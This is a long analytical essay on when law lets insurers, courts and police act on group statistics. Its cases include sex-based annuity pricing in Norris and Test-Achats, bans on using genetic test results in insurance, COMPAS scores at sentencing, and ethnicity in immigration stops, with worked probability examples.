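Marshall was writing in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris*, a 1983 U.S. Supreme Court case. Arizona let state employees defer part of their wages until retirement and then take the money as an annuity, a contract that pays a monthly sum for life. One employee, Nathalie Norris, had $199.50 a month withheld. She learned that she would receive $320 a month, while a man who had invested the same amount would receive $354, according to Education Week (1983). The insurers' tables sorted people of the same age only by sex, not by smoking, drinking, weight, or medical and family history.

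Arizona argued that the two annuities were worth the same because a woman would collect the smaller payments for longer. Marshall replied that this was true only if one used her sex to predict how long she would live, which Title VII forbade. If the same mortality table is used for both sexes, a woman's annuity is worth about 10 percent less than a man's.

The state also argued that the open-market exception applied because private insurers had set the terms. But Arizona had invited the bids and picked the companies, and employees in the plan could buy only from those companies. By five votes to four, the Court held that an employer that can't find an insurer willing to treat men and women alike must provide the annuity itself or not offer one.

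Justice Lewis Powell, in dissent, expected many employers to choose the last of these, and Arizona had stopped offering annuities after losing in the lower court. He argued that insurance exists because nobody can predict how long one person will live. Insurers could in theory use every factor that correlates with death, but collecting the data would cost too much, whereas age and sex are accurate, stable and easy to check. Powell cited a Labor Department estimate that equal benefits would cost at least $85 million to $93 million a year, or $428 million to $676 million if employers had to raise women's pensions to the level of men's.

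Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, explained that employers could use one table reflecting the average longevity of all their workers, which meant that men's future benefits could fall. She also joined the dissenters to limit the ruling to contributions made after the decision. Two insurers were already selling annuities on equal terms to men and women. In *Brown v. New York State Teachers' Retirement System*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit recounted that the retirement system had developed sex-neutral tables after the ruling. Powell's fear that annuities would disappear from employers' plans was therefore too pessimistic for at least some plans.

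### Montana's ban and its repeal

*Norris* did not apply to policies that people buy for themselves, but O'Connor noted that Congress was debating bills to end the use of sex in those too. *The High Cost of Unisex Insurance*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that pension funds would owe women money the funds had never set aside, and that men would have to subsidise women's health and disability claims. A contributor to a 1980 Society of Actuaries discussion complained that sex was a poor guide to need, since equal annuity rates would help wealthy women at the expense of poor men, and equal life insurance rates would harm poor women.

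The federal bills failed, but Montana passed its own law in 1983. From 1985 the law barred insurers from using sex or marital status in any kind of policy, and the legislature repealed it in 2021. In both 1983 and 2021, young men had more crashes than young women, and women outlived men. The accuracy of sex as a predictor therefore can't explain why the state banned its use and later allowed it again. Congress could also have overridden *Manhart* and *Norris*, because both decisions interpreted a statute. It had already amended Title VII to reject the Court's reading on pregnancy.

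### An exemption without an end date

The European Union tried to settle the question for private insurance in a 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services. Article 5(1) said that sex must not lead to different premiums or benefits in new contracts. Article 5(2) let member states permit "proportionate differences" if sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate, published data supported it. Deborah Mabbett explains in *What is the point of banning discrimination on grounds of sex in insurance?* that the European Commission had proposed a ban in 2003 and was persuaded to accept this compromise in return for a duty on insurers to publish their statistics.

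Belgium used the exemption for life insurance. A consumer organisation, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's constitutional court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the exemption itself was valid. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court declared it invalid from 21 December 2012. The Court reasoned that the directive's purpose in insurance was equal premiums and benefits, so it was based on the premise that men and women are in comparable situations. It held that an exemption that could last indefinitely worked against that purpose and was incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires equal treatment of men and women.

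The judges did not need mortality data for any of these steps. They did not find that sex fails to predict claims, or that a prediction based on sex can never justify a price. Their argument has a weak point, because the preamble that announced the aim of equal premiums also said that some risks may vary between the sexes. A government could therefore reply that men and women with different risks are not in comparable situations. The Court settled that question by relying on the legislature's aim, and an exemption with a fixed end date might have survived.

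Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the judges, had offered them a much broader argument in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010). She argued that insurers could not charge people by skin colour even if it predicted skin cancer, and that sex, which people also cannot influence, deserved the same protection. Work, diet, drinking and family circumstances all affect how long people live, and insurers used sex as a "substitute criterion" for them because it was easy to record. Kokott did not accept convenience as a justification. She mentioned that the US Supreme Court had reached a similar result more than thirty years earlier. Every government and EU institution taking part in the case opposed her conclusion, including the Commission, which could not explain to her why it had changed its mind since 2003.

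Kokott also argued that men's and women's lives had become so alike that nobody could still clearly attribute differences in health to sex. This argument is less convincing, because the exemption already required regularly updated data. If the difference between the sexes had vanished, insurers would have lost their justification for using it.

The Court adopted her conclusion but left most of this reasoning out of its judgment. Even so, the result is harder to undo than Montana's law. The Charter has the same legal force as the EU's treaties, so the EU's legislators can't restore an open-ended exemption by passing another directive.

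### Forecasts and quotes

Insurers warned that the ruling would cost women money. A study by the consultancy Oxera for the German insurers' association, summarised in *Gender and insurance* (2011), forecast that car premiums would rise by 11 percent or more for 20-year-old women and life insurance premiums by around 30 percent or more for 40-year-old women. It also forecast that 65-year-old men would get about 5 percent less from an annuity. The British Treasury forecast that women drivers would pay over £900 million more a year, according to Pinsent Masons' *Female motorists face £900m hike in annual insurance premiums, Government says*.

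Oxera expected the single price to be above the average of the two old ones. An insurer that can't charge by sex doesn't know how many men and how many women will buy, and may need extra capital in case it attracts mostly the costlier sex. As evidence, Oxera pointed to the Netherlands, which had required equal car premiums since 2008. Dutch 20-year-old drivers, male or female, paid about 80 percent more than 40-year-olds. In countries that still priced by sex, the difference was 60 to 70 percent for men and 35 to 40 percent for women. But pooling men and women can't by itself push the difference above both of those figures, so extra costs or something else about the Dutch market must have contributed.

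Three British price-comparison services published figures soon after the ban took effect. Uswitch (2013) compared quotes for over 20,000 drivers before and after 20 December 2012. Insurance Age's *Young women drivers impacted by EU gender directive* (2013) reported a September-to-December index from Confused.com and the consultancy Towers Watson. Canadian Underwriter (2013) reported an analysis by MoneySupermarket.

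| Quotes compared | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Uswitch, all ages | +8% | −6% |
| Confused.com and Towers Watson, ages 17–20 | +16.4% | −10.7% |
| MoneySupermarket, ages 17–19 | +22.1% | −11.2% |

Uswitch also found a rise of 50 percent for women of 17 and 18, far above the other two figures for young women. MoneySupermarket found no rise in typical premiums for women over 19. It reported a rise of £231 for the youngest women and a fall of £184 for the youngest men, which implies that the women's quotes went from about £1,050 to £1,280 and the men's from about £1,640 to £1,460.

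These are quotes rather than prices paid, and the services did not all compare the same ages or months. Car premiums were already falling, by 10.6 percent over the year to October 2012 according to Claims Journal's *Female Drivers in the UK Still Benefit From Lower Car Insurance Premiums* (2012), so the ruling doesn't explain the whole fall in men's quotes. But a general fall would not explain why women's quotes rose while men's fell, and until that autumn women had benefited more than men from falling prices. The ruling very probably moved money from young women to young men, by roughly as much as Oxera had forecast or more. Car quotes can't test Oxera's larger forecast, which was for life insurance.

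Uswitch found that the gap between men's and women's premiums shrank from 14 percent to 2 percent. One would expect some gap to remain while insurers can still use facts, such as occupation, that differ between men and women. Newcastle University (2016) called the evidence of the ruling's effect in Britain limited and pointed out that the Court did not require insurers to raise women's prices, since they could have lowered men's instead. That is legally correct, but an insurer that charged men the women's old price would collect less than it expected to pay in claims, so a single price was likely to fall between the two.

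### What it means to treat someone as an individual

Stevens and Burger both claimed to treat women as individuals, and philosophers have since argued about whether appealing to individual treatment can resolve such disputes. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), argued that every prediction generalises, including those that people think of as individual. A driving examiner watches a learner for half an hour and infers how she will drive for years, because people who drive well in tests usually drive well afterwards. Some good drivers fail, and they could complain just as the short-lived women in Los Angeles did. If the pension fund had replaced sex with smoking and blood pressure, a healthy non-smoker who died at 66 would still have paid for other people's long lives. Schauer thought there could be good reasons to avoid even accurate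 predictors, sex and race in particular, but that the mere fact that they generalise was not one of them.

One reply appeals to autonomy. The philosopher and legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson has argued that treating people as individuals means giving proper weight to how they have shaped their own lives, and recognising that their future choices are theirs to make. This gives a careful young man a reason to object to a car premium based on how other young men drive. His objection would be stronger if a court used his sex to score his risk of committing a crime. But the women in *Manhart* have a much weaker objection on these grounds. People influence how long they live, but they don't choose it in the way they choose to speed, and predicting that a woman will live a long time doesn't call into question her capacity to decide for herself. On this view, the European ruling on car insurance is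 easier to defend than the American one on pensions, although most of the language about individuals comes from the American case.

Others put more weight on history. Employers long used beliefs about women, some of them true on average, to keep women out of jobs and pay them less. Stevens drew on this when he wrote that classifying employees by sex tends "to preserve traditional assumptions about groups". This history explains why sex is on the list and left-handedness isn't. Blackmun's remark about stigma is a fair objection in the case of pensions, and young men have no obvious historical grievance about their car insurance. History is a better reason for a general rule than for objecting to these particular uses. If employers or insurers had to show in each case that their use of sex was harmless, many would persuade themselves that it was, and a flat ban avoids having to argue each case.

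The reply closest to Kokott's is about evidence. Economists and philosophers use "statistical discrimination" to mean treating a person according to their group's average because information about the person is missing or costly. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that we treat someone as an individual when we use the relevant information about them that we can reasonably get. Arizona's insurers did badly by that standard, since they never asked whether Norris smoked. They could answer that asking costs money. *Sex Stereotyping and Statistics*, a 1983 law review article, notes that group schemes had not found it economical to collect information about individual characteristics, partly because they would have to keep monitoring their members.

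Yet the courts made insurers remove information, when this standard would require them to add it. A table that used smoking, medical history and sex together would usually predict better than one without sex, so someone who cared only about the quality of the evidence would keep sex in the table. After O'Connor's opinion, an employer could comply with Title VII by assigning Norris the average life expectancy of its whole workforce, men included, without learning anything more about her.

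## Why legislatures barred insurers from using genetic test results

One objection to letting insurers use genetic test results is that people may decline testing if they expect a bad result to be used against them. Pricing pensions by sex doesn't raise this problem, because it doesn't change anyone's sex. The objection applies even if the results accurately predict illness and death. It grows stronger as the tests improve, because insurers then have more reason to act on the results and doctors have more use for them.

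A surcharge for a bad test result can't change anyone's genes and may discourage testing, so the argument that risk-based prices encourage care fails here. About one in 3,000 people of Anglo-Saxon descent carries a mutation in a group of DNA-repair genes. The mutation greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer, often at a young age, and regular bowel screening cuts that risk by 56 percent. If worry about insurance keeps a carrier from taking the test, the insurer gets no information and may have to pay out for a death that screening would have prevented.

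### How much fear of insurers deters testing

The most informative study, *Is uptake of genetic testing for colorectal cancer influenced by knowledge of insurance implications?* (Keogh, van Vliet and colleagues, 2009), examined a bowel cancer research project in Victoria, Australia. The project had found mutations in some families and offered their members free counselling and a test to learn their own status. Until 2003 its letters did not mention insurance. The researchers then realised that anyone who learned a result would have to disclose it when applying for new life or disability cover, and they began to warn people. The share of people who did not obtain their results rose from 19 percent (9 of 47) before the warning to 49 percent (29 of 59) after it.

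People were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those in the second were less likely to have had bowel cancer or a colonoscopy. After adjusting for such differences, Keogh and colleagues still found that the odds of declining were four times as high in the second group, though with so few people the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 12.5. The new procedure also gave people an extra chance to opt out at the start, which 11 took. Without them, 18 of the remaining 48 declined, or 38 percent, still about twice the earlier share.

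Other studies asked people why they had refused genetic testing. *Study protocol*, the plan for an Australian research project on insurance and genetics, collects several examples. In MedSeq, an American trial that put participants' genome sequences in their medical records, 25 percent of those who declined said their main reason was fear of insurance discrimination. The New York Times (2014) reported 23 out of 94 for what appears to be the same trial. The Canadian Senate heard that over a third of families with very sick children had turned down a free study because of this fear. In *Cancer genetic testing uptake in the primary care setting*, an interview study, one patient called the possible loss of life insurance "almost scarier than having cancer".

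People's stated reasons for refusing a test are weaker evidence than a change in their behavior. The percentages also leave out the many people who were afraid but took the test anyway. Most people interviewed for *Uninsurable because of a genetic test*, an Australian study, had already been tested, often because they needed to know about their health. But one interviewee had talked their children out of testing.

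Miller and Tucker (2015), in *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing*, used federal survey data on tests for cancer risk to compare American states with different genetic privacy laws. According to MIT News' *How privacy policies affect genetic testing*, 0.54 percent of people overall had taken a test. Laws that gave patients control over their data raised testing by 83 percent, to about 1 percent of people. Laws that mainly required a notice of privacy risks lowered it by 69 percent, to about 0.17 percent, which fits what happened in Victoria. But Miller and Tucker found no effect from laws against genetic discrimination, which the objection seems to call for. One possible explanation is that few people knew about these laws, since a ban can reduce fear only among people who have heard of it and believe it protects them.

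### The American law of 2008

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids American health insurers to use genetic information to set premiums or decide eligibility, and forbids employers to use it in decisions about their workers. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. A life insurance broker told The New York Times that it would be "guilt by omission" for an applicant to hide a highly predictive marker for Alzheimer's disease.

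This gap makes the MedSeq refusals hard to interpret. The researchers had explained the Act to volunteers before asking for consent, yet a quarter of those who declined cited insurance as a reason. Some may have doubted that the law would protect them, while others may have understood correctly that it did not apply to life insurers.

Australia did not need a similar rule for health cover because its private health insurers already could not vary their terms based on test results. The later dispute there was therefore about life insurance and the disability, trauma and income cover that life insurers also sell.

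### Canada's criminal law and the judges' disagreement

Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 is much broader. It bars anyone from requiring a person to take a health-related genetic test, or to reveal the result, as a condition of a contract, goods or services. It also bars refusing to deal with a person who declines, and using the results without written consent. The Act exempts health professionals and, in some respects, researchers. Anyone else who violates it faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to five years in prison.

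Quebec's government asked the province's Court of Appeal whether Parliament had the power to pass these rules, since the provinces regulate most contracts. The federal attorney general sided with Quebec against the federal law, and the court agreed that Parliament lacked the power. A patients' coalition appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada. In *Reference re Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2020), five of the nine judges upheld the rules as criminal law, but they gave two different accounts of the rules' purpose.

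Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, writing for three judges, said that the rules gave people control over what genetic tests reveal about them, to prevent discrimination and relieve the fear of it. She found that autonomy, privacy, equality and public health were interests that criminal law may protect. Parliament needed only a "reasoned apprehension of harm" and did not have to prove that the harm reached any particular level of seriousness.

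Justice Michael Moldaver, writing for two judges, based his reasoning on health. In his view, Parliament had ample evidence that people were avoiding genetic tests because they feared what others would do with the results, and that some were dying preventable deaths because they had not been tested. He saw giving people control over their results as the way to remove that fear.

Justice Nicholas Kasirer dissented for four judges. He agreed that Parliament wanted people to take tests without fear, but he saw this as promoting good health rather than suppressing a threat to it, and he thought Parliament lacked evidence of harm. He also argued that the disputed sections did not prohibit genetic discrimination, because they still let people use genetic information that someone had volunteered or that came from another source. In his view, the sections therefore did little to reduce the fear.

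Moldaver and Kasirer partly disagreed about how to describe the same event. When a carrier skips a test and later dies of bowel cancer, one can say that the carrier suffered a harm or missed a benefit. The description mattered because of how Canada divides power between Parliament and the provinces. Moldaver seems to have had the better argument on the evidence of harm, since the Victorian study involved a mutation that doctors can respond to effectively. For a disease that nobody can prevent or treat, avoiding the test would do the patient less harm and the health argument would be weaker, but Karakatsanis's arguments from privacy and equality would still apply.

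### Australia's moratorium and its replacement

In 2018 an Australian parliamentary committee worried that life insurers' use of genetic test results was reducing participation in research. The industry responded in July 2019 with a moratorium, promising not to ask for or use results unless the customer wanted cover above certain limits. *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia* (Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 367 people who had taken, been offered or become eligible for a test. Of those who answered, 84 percent had never heard of the moratorium, only 4 percent thought life insurers should be allowed to use the results, and 88 percent wanted legislation. The researchers recruited largely through patient groups, so these figures do not describe Australians in general, but members of such groups should have been more likely than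 most to know about the moratorium.

The Australian government announced a total ban on the use of adverse results in September 2024. It said Australians were "delaying or foregoing" tests because they feared losing affordable life insurance (quoted in the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Introduction* to its report on the bill). The ban came into force on 8 October 2026. Cueto (2026), in *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, reported penalties of up to $1.65 million.

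The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) bars life insurers from basing decisions on an assessment for which anyone requested or used "protected genetic information". This covers test results and the fact that a person or a blood relative has taken a test, plans to take one or has been advised to. An insurer cannot defend itself by showing that the information did not affect its assessment, and it may not get around the ban by asking for a full medical file that might contain a result. Withholding a result is not misrepresentation, so the insurer can't later refuse a claim on that basis.

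Insurers may still consider a diagnosed disease, even if a genetic test led to the diagnosis. A mutation without a diagnosis does not count as a disease under the Act. Insurers may ask about the disease's prognosis and treatment, but not for the test result. The government wanted insurers to be able to assess an applicant's current health. This exception also fits the argument about deterrence, because someone who is already ill usually has a pressing reason to see a doctor, whatever an insurer does.

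Australia's ban may not cover test results that insurers infer from other information. The Australian Human Rights Commission warned in the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Key issues* that an insurer might infer a result from someone's frequent screening or preventive drugs. It asked Parliament to cover such inferences explicitly, but the Act's definition does not mention them. The ban also gives limited help to people who were already paying more because of a test result. It applies to a policy that predates it only if the insurer and customer agree to change the policy, so a customer may have to choose between keeping the surcharge and applying again at an older age.

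The minister must order a review of the Act every five years. Reviewers must consider whether it gives people reasonable certainty about how insurers use genetic information, and look for unintended consequences. The Act does not specifically require them to check whether more people are taking tests, although increasing testing was the main reason for the ban.

### When the buyer knows more than the insurer

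Insurers worry mainly that such bans cause adverse selection. Suppose 1,000 people each buy a one-year life policy that pays 100,000. Of these, 950 have a 0.2 percent chance of dying during the year, so each costs the insurer 200 on average. The other 50 carry a mutation that raises the chance to 1 percent, so each costs 1,000 on average. If nobody knows who the carriers are, the insurer can cover expected claims by charging everyone 240.

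The carriers then take a test, and a ban stops the insurer from asking about it. They pay 240 for each 100,000 of cover, which costs the insurer 1,000 in expected claims, so each buys 500,000 instead of 100,000. Total expected claims rise from 240,000 to 440,000, and the insurer now has to charge 367 for each 100,000 of cover. If 300 of the other customers leave because this is too expensive, the price has to rise again.

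| Situation | Cover sold, in units of 100,000 | Expected claims | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who carries the mutation | 1,000 | 240,000 | 240 |
| Carriers learn their status and buy five units each | 1,200 | 440,000 | 367 |
| 300 low-risk customers then leave | 900 | 380,000 | 422 |
| All stay, but carriers can buy only two units | 1,050 | 290,000 | 276 |

At a price of 240, low-risk buyers already subsidize carriers, paying 40 more than they cost to insure. Adverse selection raises the price to 367 because carriers buy more insurance. The size of this rise depends heavily on how common the mutation is. In the example, 5 percent of buyers carry it. If one in 3,000 did, as with the bowel cancer mutations, and everything else stayed the same, the price would rise by only about half a percent. One rare mutation is therefore little threat to a large insurer, but many mutations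 together, or tests that estimate common risks for everyone, could matter more.

The evidence from real markets is much more limited than the warnings. Genetic Literacy Project's *The tricky landscape between life insurers science and consumers* (2013) repeated the geneticist Robert Green's account that some research participants had bought long-term care insurance because they learned they carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. Green said that when he told a group of insurance executives, some jumped up and shouted that the product would disappear if too many such people bought it. His account shows that people sometimes buy insurance because of a test result, but not how many do or what it costs.

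The survey by Tiller and colleagues offers limited evidence of how people behaved under the Australian moratorium. Of the 92 people who reported how they got their death cover, 27 had bought it outside the workplace pension system before their test, and only nine had done so afterwards. These figures do not suggest a rush to buy cover after testing, but most respondents had taken their test before the moratorium began, and people who had never heard of it could hardly exploit it. Better publicity would make a ban more reassuring but would also help people use it to buy extra cover.

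When Parliament considered the full ban, the Financial Advice Association Australia objected that it set no limit on how much cover someone with a worrying result could buy. The association predicted that claims and prices could rise over time, but the warning quoted by the Senate Economics Legislation Committee includes no estimate. The Council of Australian Life Insurers, whose members would pay those claims, welcomed the bill. Its members may not have expected heavy losses, or they may have been satisfied with the information they could still use. A pension industry body told the committee that around 10 percent of people who disclosed a result had been refused cover or offered worse terms, so a ban would not change the outcome for most people who disclosed.

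### Limits on how much cover people can buy

Limits on how much cover people could buy without disclosing test results dealt with the largest part of the risk while letting ordinary customers keep their results private. In the example, if the insurer could demand results from anyone who wanted more than 200,000 of cover, genetic carriers would buy two units each and the price would be 276 instead of 367. The Australian moratorium set the limits at A$500,000 for death or total permanent disability, A$200,000 for trauma, and A$4,000 a month for lost income.

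Whether the A$500,000 limit was enough depended on the customer. In 2017 the median working Australian had only A$143,000 of life cover, most of it through a pension fund. But one respondent to the survey by Tiller and colleagues complained that most insurance applicants have mortgages bigger than the limit. Two-thirds of respondents wanted a limit of at least A$1 million or no limit. People taking out a large mortgage may also be at the age when a test would help them most.

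Britain chose a narrower exception than Australia, where insurers had been able to ask anyone making a large application about any genetic test. Under a code that the British government and the insurance industry introduced in 2001, insurers may not use predictive test results. Tiller and colleagues reported in 2023 that the only exception is for people applying for more than £500,000 of life insurance, who may have to reveal a predictive test for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disease that nearly everyone with the mutation eventually develops. The exception covers the case where a buyer's private knowledge is worth most, and it will affect few people. But a person at risk of Huntington's who wants a large policy still has a reason to avoid the test.

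### Why family history usually remains allowed

Australian insurers can still ask which diseases an applicant's blood relatives have had. Insurers wanted to keep asking, and the public health researcher Jane Tiller asked Parliament to at least limit the question to parents, siblings and children. Family history often reveals part of what a genetic test would show. Each child of a parent with Huntington's has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation, so an insurer can learn a great deal about an untested child's risk from the parent's diagnosis.

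The Australian Act softens the ban by letting applicants volunteer a good result, provided that the insurer did not ask for it, has their written consent and does not use it to their disadvantage. Someone who did not inherit the family mutation can therefore avoid a surcharge for it. But as people volunteer good results, those who volunteer nothing become more likely to be carriers. Of 100 adult children of parents with Huntington's, about 50 will carry the mutation. If 40 take the test and the 20 with good results volunteer them, 50 of the remaining 80 are carriers, or 63 percent. The insurer may not ask who has taken a test, but it can notice that people with this family history who volunteer nothing cost more than they used to. If it raises their price, someone who never took the test pays more because other people volunteered their results.

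For many other conditions, family history is a poor substitute for a test. Keogh and colleagues studied people from families with a known mutation, yet about two-thirds of them had at most one parent, sibling or child with any cancer. A ban on using test results helps such people most, because someone with several affected relatives may face a surcharge even if the test result stays secret.

The argument about deterrence explains why a legislature might still let insurers use family history. People can decline a genetic test, but they usually know that their mother had cancer whether or not an insurer asks. However, if the objection is that nobody should pay more for an inherited trait they can't change, which is close to Karakatsanis's argument about equality, then family history deserves the same protection as a test result. The American Act of 2008 takes this approach within its narrower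 field by counting diseases in a person's relatives as genetic information, so a health insurer may not use them to set that person's premium.

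## Rules that let a signal count but not decide

Courts and legislators that distrust a signal often let decision-makers consider it but not base a decision on it alone. These sole-factor rules are less definite than Australia's ban, under which life insurers may use family history but not genetic test results. American judges apply sole-factor rules to risk scores at sentencing and to ethnicity in immigration stops. EU law applies them to automated decisions and to software that predicts crime.

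This compromise attracts people who disagree about norms because it keeps the signal for those who want accurate decisions and promises those who object to it that nobody will suffer because of it alone. The value of that promise depends on what the decision-maker needs besides the signal, which differs considerably between rules.

### A risk score at sentencing

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but admitted driving the car later that evening, and he pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges. A corrections officer's background report for the judge included a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses an interview and a person's criminal record to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. The judge gave the risk assessment as one of his reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced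 Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis objected that the company kept its formula secret, that the score described people like him rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley agreed that COMPAS provides only group data. But she held that a sentence is still individualized if the score is not its only basis, because the judge knows enough about the defendant to disagree with the score.

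Bradley accepted sex as an input because it made the score more accurate. In *Manhart*, the pensions case, the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to let accuracy excuse the use of sex, but it was applying a statute that listed sex as a forbidden classification. Loomis relied on the general right to due process and did not argue that the score denied him equal protection. Bradley also found too little evidence that the trial judge had considered Loomis's sex. This reason is weaker, because a judge who uses a score calculated partly from sex is using sex, even if he doesn't think about it.

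The court attached conditions. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge in writing about five things:

- The company does not disclose how it calculates the scores.
- The scores rely on group data and cannot identify particular high-risk individuals.
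- Nobody has checked the program against a Wisconsin population.
- Studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The company developed it for decisions that the corrections department makes after sentencing.

The conditions are hard to apply together. The court said that a judge may use the score to help assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but a judge who decides the offender can't be will usually send him to prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that the court had allowed judges to consider the scores but not to rely on them. The trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the score, in which case it neither harmed Loomis nor helped the judge decide.

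### Ethnicity as one factor among several

In 1973 two Border Patrol officers in southern California stopped a car because its three occupants looked Mexican. To make such a stop, American officers need "reasonable suspicion", meaning specific facts that suggest a particular person is breaking the law. An arrest requires stronger evidence. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that looking Mexican was not enough by itself to justify a stop.

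The Court still let officers consider appearance. García Hernández, in *Justice Brett Kavanaugh and racial proxies*, quotes Justice Lewis Powell's view that the likelihood that a person of Mexican ancestry was an alien was "high enough to make Mexican appearance a relevant factor". The government had told the Court that 1 to 12 million people were in the country without authorisation and that 85 percent of them were Mexican. Officers near the border could combine appearance with other facts, such as a heavily loaded car or passengers trying to hide.

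The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Powell found that ethnicity predicted something, but not enough to make a stop reasonable on that basis alone. He was judging the strength of the evidence, and did not find that officers wrong people by using ethnicity. In principle, then, ethnicity alone could justify a stop in a place where it predicted much better.

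The question came up again in June 2025, when armed and masked immigration agents began raiding car washes, farms and parks around Los Angeles. In July, Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong temporarily barred agents from stopping people based solely on one or more of four factors: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a place such as a bus stop or car wash, and type of work. The government asked to continue such stops while it appealed.

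The Supreme Court granted the request on 8 September 2025 in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*. Its order was four sentences long and gave no reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained his vote in an opinion that no other justice joined, so his reasoning is not the Court's. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson.

Kavanaugh thought the plaintiffs probably had no right to an order about future stops, since they could not show that agents were likely to stop them again. He also thought the stops were probably lawful. He wrote that ethnicity alone cannot create reasonable suspicion but can be a relevant factor along with others. The other factors he listed were the large number of people in the area illegally, the places where they look for work, the jobs they often do, and the limited English many of them speak. He considered the burden on lawful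 residents small, because agents would question them briefly and let them go.

Sotomayor agreed that ethnicity alone is not enough, but she denied that adding the other three factors made it enough. Quoting an earlier case, she wrote that the four together described "a very large category of presumably innocent" people. Frimpong's order still let agents stop anyone about whom they had some additional fact. Sotomayor also disputed that the stops were brief. Agents had pushed one plaintiff, a US citizen, against a fence with his arms twisted behind his back, and had taken another citizen from his job to a warehouse for questioning.

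Both opinions therefore accept that ethnicity cannot be the sole factor. Kavanaugh treats language, place and work as separate facts that can supplement ethnicity, while Sotomayor thinks they mostly describe the same population in more detail.

### What the Los Angeles figures imply

Some arithmetic helps to judge who is right. The government estimated that 10 percent of people in the district were there unlawfully. Sotomayor complained that it cited no source and added that nearly 47 percent of the district's population identified as Hispanic or Latino. Neither opinion gives the Latino share of people there unlawfully, so the calculation assumes 90 percent. It also assumes, generously to the agents, that they can tell who is Latino by looking.

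Of every 1,000 people in the district, 100 are then there unlawfully and 90 of those are Latino. There are 470 Latino people in all, so 380 are there lawfully. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a person who looks Latino is there unlawfully:

P(unlawful | Latino) = P(Latino | unlawful) × P(unlawful) ÷ P(Latino) = 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 0.19

The signal raises the chance that a person is there unlawfully from 10 percent to about 19 percent, so about four in five of the people it applies to are there lawfully. The assumption that 90 percent of the people there unlawfully are Latino has little effect, since the chance would be only 21 percent even if all of them were.

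Ethnicity is still an accurate signal in the sense used throughout this report. On the same assumptions, only 10 of the 530 people who are not Latino, or about 2 percent, are there unlawfully, so the chance is ten times as high for Latinos. An agency that wanted only to find the most people without lawful status per stop would use ethnicity. But lawful residents would bear most of the harm from its mistakes, and García Hernández notes that almost three-quarters of working-age Latinos in Los Angeles County are US citizens.

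### Why a second factor is easy to find

The effect of adding factors is easier to see in odds. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds with the signals = starting log-odds + weight of signal 1 + weight of signal 2 + ...

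A signal's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among people there unlawfully to its frequency among people there lawfully. In the example, 90 percent of the first group and 42 percent of the second are Latino, so the ratio is 2.13 and the weight is 0.76. The formula holds if the signals are independent of one another within each group.

Suppose an agent also sees someone waiting at a particular bus stop, and that people present unlawfully are 1.5 times as likely as others to wait there. Courts do not put a number on reasonable suspicion, but suppose it requires a 25 percent chance that the person is present unlawfully, or log-odds of −1.10.

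| What the agent takes into account | Log-odds | Chance of unlawful presence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | −2.20 | 10% |
| Bus stop only | −1.79 | 14% |
| Ethnicity only | −1.44 | 19% |
| Ethnicity and bus stop | −1.03 | 26% |

Ethnicity alone doesn't reach the threshold, and an agent who also considers the bus stop has not relied on ethnicity alone. But ethnicity accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in log-odds, and without it the agent could not have stopped the person.

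A ban on sole reliance requires some other evidence but doesn't limit how much weight the signal gets. Suppose that a score multiplies the odds by 50 and some other fact multiplies them by 1.01. A decision based on both would comply, although the score provided more than 99 percent of the change in log odds. A court could read the rule more strictly and require that the signal never reach the threshold by itself. In the Los Angeles example, its weight would then have to stay below 1.10, the distance from the starting log odds of −2.20 to the threshold of −1.10. But a signal with a weight of 1.09 would still be allowed, and almost any other supporting fact would then be enough to reach the threshold.

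The second factor may also give much of the same information as the first. According to a figure Sotomayor cites, just over 37 percent of people in Los Angeles County speak Spanish at home. Suppose that 37 percent of the district speaks Spanish, that all of these speakers are Latino, and that they include 80 of the 100 people there unlawfully. Then 80 of the 370 Latino Spanish speakers, or 22 percent, are there unlawfully. Hearing Spanish raises the chance only from 19 to 22 percent. An agent who treated language as independent evidence would multiply the odds by about 2.5 and estimate the chance at 37 percent.

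This supports Sotomayor's view of language, at least on these assumptions. The type of work and the place could add more, since a corner where contractors hire day labourers may attract many people who can't take jobs that require papers. Kavanaugh thought so but gave no figures. Even good figures would not settle the normative question of how many lawful residents agents may stop for each person they are looking for.

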